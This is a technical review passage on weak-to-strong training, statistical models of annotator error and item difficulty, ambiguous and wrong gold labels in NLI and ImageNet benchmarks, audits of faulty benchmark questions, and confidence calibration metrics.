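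Pretraining alone does not explain why the studies disagree. In a second experiment, on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues used image features from a pretrained network, and larger classifiers still did worse on the worst group. A clearer difference is that they gave rare groups extra weight during training. Strong students are usually pretrained and then finetuned without such weights, so the more favourable results are probably more relevant to them. But those results come from training on gold labels, while a student in weak-to-strong training learns from labels that may already contain the supervisor's shortcut.

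### Weak-to-strong training with a shortcut

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* examines that case in theory and on images. The researchers use the term "minority group" for examples that break the shortcut. This group makes up a share η_ℓ of the gold-labelled data that train the supervisor and a share η_u of the unlabelled data that the supervisor labels for the student, and the two shares may differ.

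They first analyse a regression problem in which both models could represent the correct answer. Suppose that the student has plenty of weak labels and represents the two groups in a way unrelated to the supervisor's. If η_t is the minority share in the test data, their theorems imply that the student's improvement over the supervisor is proportional to

(k − 1) + D [(η_t − η_ℓ)² − (η_u − η_ℓ)²]

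Here k is at least 2, and is larger if the supervisor's representation of the groups is more complex. D measures how far apart the groups are in that representation, relative to the spread within each group. The improvement shrinks as the squared difference between η_u and η_ℓ grows.

For example, suppose k is 2, D is 20, and the minority group makes up half of the test data and 40% of the supervisor's training data. If the pool is also 40% minority, the expression equals 1.2 and the student improves on its supervisor. If the pool is 10% minority, it equals −0.6 and the student does worse than its supervisor, however many weak labels it has. This happens because a regression is most reliable near the average of its training data. In this simplified case, the student learns the supervisor's average behaviour over the pool, so it picks up the least error when the pool has the same mix of groups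 as the supervisor's training data.

The researchers then tested ten pairs of pretrained image models on four datasets. In three datasets, including Waterbirds, the shortcut was the background, and in the fourth it was the link between age and gender in photographs of faces. They kept the pretrained models fixed and trained only a final classification layer. When the supervisor was trained on balanced data, raising the minority share of the pool increased the student's average gain in 36 of 40 comparisons.

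When the supervisor was trained on the original data, in which the minority share was 5% or less, balancing the pool had the opposite effect. The student's average gain fell in 32 of 40 comparisons, and its gain on the worst group fell in 22 of 30. Balancing data is a standard remedy for shortcuts, but it assumes that the labels are correct. If a supervisor mislabels 5% of majority images and 60% of minority ones, balancing a pool with 5% minority images raises the share of wrong labels from about 8% to about 33%.

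The study also proposes a second round of training. After the student has learned from the weak labels, the researchers keep the part of the pool on which it is most confident and retrain it there. They use a loss that gives less weight to labels the student strongly disagrees with:

loss = (1 − p^q) / q

In this formula, p is the student's probability for the weak label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. If the student gives the weak label a probability of 1%, the usual loss is 4.6, but this loss is 1.4 with q at 0.7.

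Retraining raised average accuracy over ordinary weak-to-strong training in 67 of 70 comparisons. The average relative gains ranged from 4% to 12% across the four datasets. With a biased supervisor and a balanced pool, accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds rose by a relative 32%. In that setting, most of the benefit came from selecting confident examples, and less came from changing the loss.

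The researchers found that almost all the selected images in that setting came from the majority group and had correct weak labels. Retraining therefore helped mainly by leaving out the images on which the supervisor was most often wrong. It did not correct their labels, and a developer who used it would still need gold labels to measure the student's performance on those images.

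## Item difficulty and the errors of human annotators

If the weak supervisors are people, a developer without gold labels can ask several of them to label each item and compare their answers. Statisticians built models for such data long before machine learning depended on it. The earliest let an annotator's error rate depend only on the true class, and later ones also let it depend on the item's difficulty.

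### One matrix per annotator

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often each observer makes mistakes in a patient's record when nobody knows the true answers. They gave each observer a confusion matrix, which is a transition matrix for one person. They also assumed that observers' errors are independent once we know the true class. If e₁(l | c) is the probability that annotator 1 gives label l to an item of class c, then the probability of a set of labels from m annotators is

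P(l₁, …, lₘ | c) = e₁(l₁ | c) × … × eₘ(lₘ | c)

The fitting procedure is expectation-maximization (EM), which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure". It starts with provisional probabilities for each item's true class, such as each class's share of the annotators' votes. It then alternates between estimating each annotator's matrix, by comparing that person's labels with the provisional classes, and using the matrices to update the class probabilities.

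The method needs no gold labels because it can infer error rates from how often annotators disagree. Suppose two annotators have the same flip rate r on two balanced classes. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on a fraction 2r(1 − r) of items. If they disagree on 18% of items and do better than chance, r must be 10%.

This reasoning fails if some items are hard for everyone. Suppose three annotators each have the flip rates of the invented example (4% on easy items, 35% on hard ones and 80% on shortcut-breaking ones), and their errors are independent within each group of items. Each pair then disagrees on 16.5% of items, and the fitted model gives each annotator a flip rate of 9%.

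| | According to the fitted model | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate of each annotator | 9% | 14% |
| Majority labels that are wrong | 2.3% | 10.5% |
| Unanimous labels that are wrong | 0.1% | 4.5% |

The model reproduces the frequency of every combination of three votes exactly, so no one could tell from the votes that its estimates are wrong. On the shortcut-breaking items, taking the majority label raises the error rate from 80% to 90%. Adding a fourth annotator would give some evidence of the problem, because about 7.6% of items would then split two against two, while a model with a flip rate of 9% predicts 4.1%.

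### Agreement by luck

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, calculated how much chance can contribute to agreement between annotators. In their model, annotators always agree on easy items and flip a coin on hard ones. Suppose two annotators label 1,000 items and agree on 900. With fair coins, they disagree on half of the hard items, so 100 disagreements imply about 200 hard items. The other 100 or so hard items are among the 900 agreements and can't be distinguished from easy ones. Allowing for random variation, up to 13.8% of the agreed items may be hard, at 95% confidence.

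Researchers usually judge such data by Cohen's kappa, which corrects the rate of agreement for chance. Kappa is 0.8 in this example, well above the common threshold of 0.67. To be 95% sure that no more than 5% of the agreed items are hard, two annotators could disagree on at most 33 of the 1,000 items.

Additional annotators help, because five people who guess on a hard item as if flipping fair coins will all agree only once in 16 tries. If all five annotators agree on 660 of 1,000 items, at most about 5% of those 660 are hard, even though kappa may be only 0.64. In a study of English definite descriptions, two annotators disagreed on 121 of 992 cases. Under the model, up to 15% of the cases they agreed on were hard.

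### Ability and difficulty in one formula

Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added a difficulty for each item. Their model, GLAD, applies to tasks with two classes. It gives each annotator an ability α and each item an inverse difficulty β, which is always positive:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

The table shows the result for two invented annotators and two invented items.

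| | Easy item (β = 2) | Hard item (β = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled annotator (α = 2) | 98% | 62% |
| Less skilled annotator (α = 0.5) | 73% | 53% |

As an item gets harder, β approaches zero and every annotator's chance of labeling it correctly approaches one half. An annotator with an ability of zero is guessing, and one with a negative ability tends to give the wrong label.

Each vote adds αβ to the log odds of the label it supports, so a skilled annotator's vote counts as much as four votes from less skilled annotators in this example. Because β is positive and the same for every vote on an item, the item's difficulty cannot change which label is most probable if the classes are equally common and we know the annotators' abilities. It does change how confident we should be in that label. Difficulty also affects the estimates of ability, because disagreeing with others lowers an annotator's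 estimated ability less on a hard item than on an easy one.

Whitehill and colleagues also fitted their model by EM, using gradient ascent to adjust the abilities and difficulties in each round. If every ability doubles and every β halves, the model's predictions stay the same, so prior assumptions about typical values have to set the scale. Users can fix the labels of items whose correct labels are known, which improves the other estimates.

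In one simulation, 50 annotators labelled 1,000 images. All of them labelled the easy half correctly. On the hard half, good annotators were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of all images, compared with 8.4% for the Dawid-Skene model and 11.2% for a majority vote. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad annotators as 25 to 1, but it must be the reverse, because the majority vote would almost never have been wrong if most annotators were good.

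The Dawid-Skene model did worse because it weights annotators by their average accuracy over all images. Good annotators are right 97.5% of the time and bad ones 77%, so the model counts one good vote as much as about three bad ones. On the hard images, one good vote should count as much as about 18 bad ones.

Whitehill and colleagues also asked paid online workers to distinguish smiles of enjoyment from social smiles in 160 photographs, and compared the results with the judgement of two certified experts. GLAD labelled 125 photographs correctly, and a majority vote labelled 115 correctly. Labelling every smile as social would have been correct for 102, so neither method did especially well.

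### Items that most people get wrong

GLAD cannot represent an item on which competent annotators are usually wrong. If α and β are positive, the probability of a correct label is always above one half. In the simplest item response model, by contrast, difficulty is subtracted from ability, so a hard enough item can defeat almost everyone. A common extension, which *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses, adds a discrimination a, which measures how sharply an item separates able respondents from less able ones:

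P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ability − difficulty)))

These models are straightforward to fit when we know the right answers. We mark each response right or wrong and look for the abilities and difficulties that make those marks most probable. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty doesn't change these probabilities, so we usually set the average difficulty to zero. But as *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (2026) points out, we can't mark a crowd's responses without the true labels.

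Annotators' votes alone do not reveal whether an item that 80% of them call positive really is positive. GLAD resolves the question by assuming that competent people do better than chance on every item. *CleanPatrick* (2025), which adapted GLAD to medical images, gives each image a single number whose sign indicates the class and whose size indicates how easy the image is. Because of this assumption, an image that nearly everyone mislabels gets a large number with the wrong sign and looks like an easy member of the other class.

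### Several kinds of difficulty

People who share a misconception may still do well on other items. Welinder, Branson and colleagues (2010), in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, therefore described each image by a list of numbers x, one for each feature that matters to the task. An annotator has a list of weights w for those features and a threshold τ for giving a positive label:

P(positive label) = Φ(w·x − τ)

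Here w·x is the weighted sum of the features, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. An annotator with larger weights is more consistent. An image is hard if it lies near the boundary between the classes.

Suppose the task is to say whether a picture shows a duck. One feature separates ducks from geese, and the other separates ducks from grebes, a family of diving birds that look like ducks. The numbers below are invented, and the threshold is zero.

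| Chance of answering "duck" | Duck, x = (1, 1) | Grebe, x = (1, −2) | Goose, x = (−2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator who uses both features, w = (1, 1) | 98% | 16% | 16% |
| Annotator who knows only about geese, w = (1.5, 0) | 93% | 93% | 0.1% |

The second annotator is almost perfect on geese and nearly always wrong about grebes. No single ability can produce both results in GLAD.

Welinder and colleagues fitted the model by searching for the values that are most probable given the labels and prior assumptions. They adjusted the annotators' weights and thresholds while holding the images' features fixed, then did the reverse, and repeated these steps, usually for fewer than 20 rounds. Describing images by two features takes more labels than describing them by one.

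Annotators judged whether each of 240 photographs showed a duck, with 40 annotators per photograph. They formed roughly three groups. Some accepted only ducks, some also accepted grebes, and some accepted both grebes and geese. The multidimensional model was right on 75.4% of the photographs, a majority vote on 68.3% and GLAD on 60.4%. Since 140 of the photographs showed no duck, answering "no" every time would have scored 58.3%.

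GLAD probably did badly because it does not model an annotator's readiness to answer "duck". In simulations, Welinder and colleagues found that it did worse than a majority vote when annotators' thresholds varied widely. Their own model can correct for a misconception only if enough annotators do not share it. If everyone had called grebes ducks, the labels would have contained no evidence of the mistake.

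### Human labels on CIFAR images

The CIFAR labels that Wei and colleagues collected can be checked against known answers. Their test rejected the class-level noise model for CIFAR-10 as a whole and for each of its ten classes except automobiles. For CIFAR-100, they collected one label per image, and about 40% of the labels were wrong. The same test rejected the class-level model for the whole dataset (p ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁶), but the labels in about 50 of the 100 classes were compatible with it.

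Small samples may partly explain this. Each CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, a tenth as many as a CIFAR-10 class, and the test divides them into five clusters. A flip rate of 40% measured on 100 images has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the test could miss moderate differences between clusters.

The class-level model may also fit better when classes are narrow, because knowing the class then reveals much of an image's difficulty. Training results are consistent with this. On CIFAR-100, a network trained in the standard way lost only 1.2 points of accuracy when it learned from human labels instead of synthetic labels with the same average matrix. This loss was no larger than the variation between repeated runs, and much smaller than the loss on CIFAR-10.

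Some errors in CIFAR-100 were systematic. Workers labeling pictures of pine trees, shrews and streetcars chose one particular wrong class more often than the right one, so more votes of the same kind would only make the wrong label look more certain.

Unanimous labels were much more reliable on CIFAR-10, where fewer than 1% were wrong, compared with 4.5% in the invented example.

Difficulty is also hard to separate from ability in these data. Wei and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 images into ten batches at random, so the batches should have been about equally difficult, but 25% of labels were wrong in one batch and 13% in another. Differences between the workers must explain most of that gap, and the researchers suspected that more workers had carelessly labeled the worse batch. A disputed image in that batch may therefore be no harder than an undisputed image in the other.

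Workers labelled 201 images each on average, which is usually enough to estimate a person's ability. But each image had only three labels. An image with a flip rate of 35% will get three correct labels 27% of the time, and will then look easy. With a single label per image, as in CIFAR-100, nobody can estimate an image's difficulty from the labels.

Working conditions also affect error rates. The workers had two minutes to label ten images and were paid three cents plus a possible bonus. An earlier project, CIFAR-10H, set no time limit and removed participants who did badly on easy images. Only about 5% of its labels were wrong, compared with about 18% here. It used the CIFAR-10 test images instead of the training images, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Many of a hurried annotator's errors may therefore come from haste, and a developer could reduce them without finding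 annotators with more expertise.

### How hard cases harm a learner

In *Learning with Annotation Noise* (2009), Beigman and Beigman Klebanov asked whether coin-flip labels on hard training items can make a learner misclassify easy test items. They call the share of easy test items misclassified for this reason the "hard case bias".

They first considered a learner that picks the straight boundary with the fewest training errors. In the worst case, the hard items form a band close to the true boundary, with a few easy items between the band and the boundary. If the coin flips that label the hard items happen to favour one class, the learner can reduce its training errors by moving its boundary past the band, even though it then misclassifies those easy items.

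For N items, the imbalance between the coin flips grows only as √N, so the hard case bias shrinks as 1/√N. If 1,500 of 10,000 items are hard, an imbalance of two standard deviations is 2√1500, or about 77 labels. The learner could then misclassify up to 77 of the 8,500 easy items, or 0.9%, to fit the coin flips.

Finding that boundary takes too long on large datasets, so practical algorithms minimize something else. The voted perceptron, then widely used in language processing, moves its boundary whenever it misclassifies a training item, and moves it further for items that are further away. It classifies a new item by a vote among all the boundaries it had during training. If the hard items lie far from the boundary on one side, their random labels repeatedly move the boundary past easy items, which are then misclassified. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov showed that the hard case bias can then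 stay constant no matter how large the dataset is.

That proof assumes an unfavourable arrangement of the hard items and a simplified perceptron whose boundary only moves sideways, so it does not show how much such errors would harm a pretrained language model. It does show that a learner that tolerates randomly scattered errors may not tolerate the same number in one region.

Beigman and Beigman Klebanov suggested having a second person label the data and leaving out the items on which the two annotators disagree, which should expose about half of the hard items. This works if annotators guess at random on hard items. On the shortcut-breaking items of the invented example, where each annotator is wrong 80% of the time, both would be wrong on 64% of items and both right on 4%, so 94% of the labels left in that group after removing disagreements would be wrong.

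### Language models as annotators

Researchers now apply the same statistical models to labels from language models. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends treating each language model as an annotator and using Dawid-Skene or GLAD when the language models often disagree. GLAD has fewer parameters and accounts for item difficulty, while Dawid-Skene can represent a language model that mistakes class A for class B more often than B for A. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) replaces a student's ability with the quality of the text under evaluation, and test items with differently worded prompts to a single judge.

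*IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) raises the main objection, that language models' errors are not independent even among items of the same class. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) replaces the independence assumption with a term for each pair of judges, and lets that term differ between the true classes.

Ignoring differences in question difficulty can be a serious mistake even when all the answers come from one model. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) studied wrong consensus, where a model's most common answer to a question is wrong. In three of four tests on GPQA, a calculation that gave every question the same average difficulty predicted a wrong-consensus rate of at most 0.6%. The observed rates across all four tests were 42% to 60%. A model can choose the same plausible wrong option every time it answers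 a question.

*On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence of several aggregation methods with how often their labels were right. On 39 datasets labelled by people, Dawid-Skene and GLAD tended to be overconfident, while the winning label's share of the vote tended to understate how likely that label was to be right. We would expect both results if human errors were partly but not entirely independent.

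They also had people and language models label the same 800 pairs of sentences. The figures below are average gaps between confidence and accuracy.

| Method | Human annotators | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 16.9% | 1.5% |
| Dawid-Skene | 6.8% | 8.9% |

Dawid-Skene was the better calibrated of the two methods for human annotators but the worse calibrated for language models. One possible reason is that the language models' errors coincided more often, so extra votes added less evidence than Dawid-Skene assumes. But this result comes from a single dataset, and the two groups may also have differed in accuracy.

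Adjusting for item difficulty does not necessarily account for shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* measured the difficulty of comparisons between pairs of responses by how weaker, open models had judged them. Adjusting for this difficulty left the average error correlation between leading models almost unchanged on one dataset, at 0.47, and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. On the first dataset, the weaker models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. The comparisons that were hard for the weaker models were mostly not the ones the leading models got wrong, so the adjustment could have little effect.

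## Telling an ambiguous label from a wrong one

When a weak label differs from the gold label, researchers normally count the difference as the weak supervisor's error. But the gold label may be wrong instead, or the input may have no single right label. Difficulty scores do not separate these cases well, and all three can fall in the hard-to-learn region of a data map.

Two sentence pairs from SNLI show the difference. For the first, annotators judged whether a woman on a bench wearing headphones must be listening to music. Three of the five original annotators said yes, and that became the gold label. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) collected 100 new labels for each pair, and 93 of those for the first pair were "neutral", meaning that she may or may not be. For the second pair, annotators judged whether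 a person gliding with a huge parachute is falling to safety, and the new labels split evenly between "yes" and "neutral". A weak model that answered "neutral" to both would have two errors against the original labels, but it would be right about the headphones, and half of the new annotators would agree with it about the parachute.

| Reason for the mismatch | Did the weak supervisor err? | Effect of training on the weak label |
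|---|---|---|
| The weak label is wrong | Yes | Teaches a mistake, unless the student overrides it |
| The gold label is wrong | Usually not | Usually teaches the right answer, which a faulty test may mark as wrong |
| No single label is right | Only relative to a chosen convention | Teaches one of several acceptable answers |

Errors can also go uncounted, because a wrong weak label that matches a wrong gold label looks correct.

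### Disagreement that more labels do not remove

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether disagreement about such sentence pairs is just noise. Fifty people rated each of 500 pairs, using a slider to show how likely the second sentence was to be true given the first. If disagreement were noise, the ratings for a pair should scatter around one value. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted a single bell curve and a mixture that could have several, then checked how well each predicted ten ratings they had held back.

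On most pairs, people agreed on one value, apart from some scatter. On about 20% of pairs, the mixture had a second cluster with more than a fifth of the weight, and the extra clusters generally helped to predict the held-out ratings. The rating for one such pair depended on whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

People's ratings varied more when they had more context. In a separate set of examples, the variance of the ratings was 0.34 when people compared single words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 when they also read a full paragraph. The evidence that ratings formed clusters was also stronger with sentences and paragraphs than with single words. Longer texts take more effort, which could lead people to rate less carefully and make the ratings more scattered, but careless ratings should not form clusters.

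Nie and colleagues studied how such disagreement affects measured accuracy. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 labels for each of 3,113 examples from SNLI and MNLI on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. It also covers 1,532 examples from a task in which people choose the more likely explanation of a short story. The new majority label differed from the original gold label on 25% of the SNLI examples and 32% of the MNLI examples. These changes affect 4% of the full SNLI development set and 5% of the full MNLI one.

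They then tested nine language models of the time, including BERT and RoBERTa. Accuracy fell from about 90% on the examples with the most human agreement to about 50% on those with the least, where some models did no better than if they had always given the most common label. The human votes do not depend on the models' errors, so this is good evidence that errors concentrate on examples that people dispute.

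Errors on examples that divide annotators are weaker evidence that the models lack ability. The gold label here is the one that won the vote, so if the vote was 55 to 45, a person chosen at random would match it only 55% of the time. Even with 100 voters, the majority label can change when different people vote. When Nie and colleagues asked another 100 people about a sample of the examples, the new majority matched the first on 94% of the SNLI examples and 86% of the MNLI ones.

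### Asking annotators for their reasons

Disagreement alone does not prove that an example is ambiguous. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes a task on which annotators disagreed although usually only one label was correct. The researchers attributed the disagreement to the difficulty of imagining a different scenario. More votes of the same kind would not have revealed this difficulty.

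In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators gave one or more labels to each of 500 MNLI examples from ChaosNLI and wrote a sentence explaining each label. At least a month later, they saw all the labels and explanations, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation for it.

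In one example, annotators read that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents and judged whether inserts can cost as much as $5. They gave all three possible labels, so the example looked ambiguous. On review, the annotator who had answered "yes" and the one who had answered "no" both rejected their own explanations, which left only "neutral".

Before the review, the 500 examples had an average of 1.76 different labels each, or 878 in total. The annotators withdrew 129 of these. If each example had only one right label, at least 378 would have been wrong, so recognized errors account for at most about a third of the extra labels. The rest may be real ambiguity, or mistakes that the annotators still believed. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues instead kept only labels with an explanation that at least two of the other three annotators accepted, 642 remained, or 1.28 per example.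 The estimated amount of ambiguity therefore depends on whether annotators judge their own labels or each other's. The examples were also chosen for disagreement, so these figures would be lower for MNLI as a whole.

The 129 known errors made it possible to test difficulty scores directly. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious.

| Method | Average precision | Errors among the 100 most suspicious labels |
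|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7% | 15 |
| Mean confidence from a data map | 22.8% | 24 |
| GPT-4, reading the explanations | 31.3% | 46 |
| Votes of 100 people in ChaosNLI | 32.5% | 35 |
| The other annotators' judgements of the explanations | 46.5% | 47 |

The data map did only a little better than chance at finding wrong labels. About half of the 100 labels it ranked as most suspicious were valid but came from examples with more than one valid label, so it was largely detecting ambiguity. It was more useful for breaking ties when labels were ranked by how many of the four annotators had chosen them. This combination gave an average precision of 50.4%, the best in the study.

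The comparison somewhat favours the methods that used explanations, since the definition of an error also depends on explanations. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) adds that VariErr's two rounds let statisticians estimate an item's difficulty separately from stable differences between annotators, which is hard to do with the previous section's annotator models when each person votes only once.

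### Wrong gold labels

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched ten widely used datasets for faulty labels. They flagged examples where a trained network gave another label a much higher probability than the original, and five online workers then compared the two labels. They counted the original label as faulty if fewer than three workers supported it. By this standard, an average of at least 3.3% of labels were faulty across the datasets.

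Only 49% of the 2,916 faults in ImageNet's validation set had a clear correction. In another 20%, most workers thought that both labels applied, and in 10%, most thought that neither did. The workers reached no majority on the rest.

The search also missed many faulty labels. It used the class-level noise model to estimate how many labels to flag. Experts who checked a sample of the unflagged ImageNet images found that 16% had faulty labels. Only 3.2% had a clearly better label, and 9.1% fitted both of the labels offered. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that about 20% of ImageNet's validation labels have some fault.

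Correcting the labels hardly changed how 34 ImageNet networks ranked on the full test set, but it nearly reversed their ranking on the corrected images. On those images, NASNet, a large network, fell from first place to 29th, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. If corrected images had made up 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%, ResNet-18 would have beaten the larger ResNet-50 overall. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks learn the labellers' systematic mistakes as well as the real categories.

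How the images were selected may explain part of the reversal. A ResNet-50 network flagged the images and proposed the corrections, which gives an advantage to networks that resemble it. Still, the result shows that a small model can be right on examples where the benchmark counts it as wrong and counts a large model as right.

Wrong labels can also make a large model look worse than it is. The blind label check by Zhong and colleagues found signs of this where BERT-MINI beat BERT-LARGE, and the full results for MNLI separate wrong labels from debatable ones:

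| Reviewer's view of the gold label | Examples favouring MINI | Other examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 66% | 86% |
| Debatable but reasonable | 17% | 5% |
| Wrong | 9% | 5% |
| Unsure | 5% | 1% |

Most of the 20-point difference in correct labels comes from debatable and uncertain cases, and only 4 points come from labels the reviewer judged wrong. The reviewer saw about 50 examples of each kind, so the 4 points could be due to chance. On two other datasets, the gold label was correct for 55% and 60% of the examples that favoured MINI, compared with 88% and 87% of the others.

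Label problems explain only part of the small model's advantage. Examples that favoured MINI by at least 90 points made up about 0.9% of MNLI. If two thirds of them have correct labels, MINI still succeeds where LARGE reliably fails on about 0.6% of the dataset.

### What remains of strong models' errors

Faulty labels matter more as models improve, because they make up a growing share of the remaining errors. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned parts of fifteen older benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question that any model got wrong. They corrected wrong labels and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete.

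| Benchmark | Questions | Removed as unclear | Answer corrected | Average errors per model, before and after | Share of errors due to faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (reading) | 250 | 66 | 6 | 26.4 → 2.3 | 91% |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading) | 250 | 86 | 4 | 56.2 → 9.9 | 82% |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 18.8 → 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 300 | 26 | 1 | 10.1 → 5.2 | 48% |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 0 | 20.5 → 19.5 | 5% |

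Faults in the questions or official answers caused more than half of the models' errors on eight of the fourteen text benchmarks. Across all fourteen, Vendrow and colleagues removed 310 of 3,062 questions as unclear and corrected 26 answers, so unclear questions were about twelve times as common as wrong answers. The true number of faults is probably higher, because the method could not find a fault if every model gave the official answer.

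The models made real errors too. Most failed a question about what became full of ink when someone stirred coffee with a pen. Those models date from January 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But later audits of harder tests have found similar faults in the tests themselves. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 of the benchmark's 500 programming problems, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems they reviewed, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions or checked for features that the problem did not mention. Three experts had approved each problem before it entered the benchmark.

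OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation after finding that roughly 30% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Strong models also sometimes pass faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included a detail the tests required, which it had memorized from the software's release notes. An audit limited to failures would miss such problems.

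### How faulty labels inflate error overlap

Suppose that a test has two possible answers and that a weak and a strong model err independently on clear examples, with probabilities w and s. A share a of the examples is ambiguous, and the gold label for each of these is one of two equally good answers, chosen at random. Each model then misses the gold label on half of the ambiguous examples, and

P(both marked wrong) = (1 − a)ws + ab

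Here b is the probability that both models miss the gold label on an ambiguous example. This probability is 1/4 if they choose independently and 1/2 if they always choose the same answer. A wrong gold label has an even stronger effect, because both models are counted as wrong whenever both answer correctly.

The table uses w = 15% and s = 5%. The last column has half as many faulty examples as the two before it, which gives the models the same measured error rates.

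| | No faults | 10% ambiguous, independent choices | 10% ambiguous, same choices | 5% wrong gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model marked wrong | 15% | 18.5% | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| Strong model marked wrong | 5% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Both marked wrong | 0.8% | 3.2% | 5.7% | 4.8% |
| Expected if errors were independent | 0.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Share of the strong model's errors that the weak model shares | 15% | 33% | 60% | 50% |

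The weak and strong models don't tend to fail on the same clear examples, but if a tenth of the test examples are ambiguous, the weak model can appear to share most of the strong model's errors.

The same calculation can be applied roughly to the twelve weak-strong pairs that Goel and colleagues tested, where both models were wrong on 10.8% of examples instead of the 2.8% expected by chance. Faulty gold labels could explain all of this overlap only if about 12% of the labels were wrong, or if about 21% of the examples were ambiguous and both models always chose the same answer on them. Those shares are higher than most of the audits above found, so faulty labels may well explain a substantial part of the overlap, but probably not all of it.

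PGR is less sensitive to ambiguity than accuracy is. If the supervisor, the student and the strong ceiling all match the gold label on half of the ambiguous examples, every difference between their accuracies shrinks by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. The cancellation fails if the strong model trained on gold labels learns which of two acceptable answers the labellers preferred. The ceiling is then too high, and PGR understates how much the student recovered.

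### The cost of finding out

A developer can collect repeated labels, ask annotators for explanations or pay experts to review the examples. Five labels are often too few to detect ambiguity, because even when people are evenly divided between two labels, at least four of five annotators will choose the same one 37.5% of the time.

| Method | Approximate work per example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
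| 100 labels, as in ChaosNLI | 20 minutes in total | Mistakes that most people make |
| Labels and explanations from four people, reviewed later, as in VariErr | 20 minutes in total | Mistakes that the annotators still believe |
| Two expert reviews of an image, as for ImageNet | 2 minutes, plus discussion of disagreements | Mistakes that the experts share |

A hundred quick labels take about as much work as four sets of explanations, but the explanations require better-trained people. Weber-Genzel and colleagues' annotators were graduate students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers. Nie and colleagues paid online workers up to 5 cents per label, or up to $5 per example. Their entry test and later checks excluded more than half of the applicants for the SNLI and MNLI tasks. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski paid 1.5 cents per rating.

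The time experts need depends heavily on the task. The ImageNet experts spent 67 seconds on each image, versus 5 for online workers, and still disagreed on 23% of images before discussing them. At that speed, two experts would need a combined total of about 1,900 hours to check all 50,000 validation images. A programming problem takes far more effort to check than a photograph, and OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of its 138 problems.

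A developer measuring error overlap can avoid most of this work by reviewing only the examples that both models got wrong and a random sample of the rest. The reviewers should not know which group an example came from, as in the check by Zhong and colleagues. The random sample is needed to estimate how often the models match a faulty gold label, because those matches are scored as correct.

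## Whether a small model's confidence reveals its errors

If the weak supervisor is a model, it can give a confidence score for each label, which costs much less than having people check the labels. If the scores are lower on wrong labels, a developer can drop the least confident labels before training the student, without collecting any gold labels.

### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated if it is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives a confidence of 70%, and likewise at every other level. Researchers usually measure miscalibration by the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort N answers into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

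ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b. To pick out errors, confidence must also be higher on correct answers than on wrong ones. The usual measure is AUC, the area under the ROC curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

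A model can do well on ECE and badly on AUC, or the reverse. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right on 30% of questions and reports 30% confidence on every one. Its ECE is near zero, but its AUC is 0.5. A model that reports 99% confidence on its correct answers and 98% on its wrong ones has a perfect AUC, but its ECE is high if it is wrong half the time.

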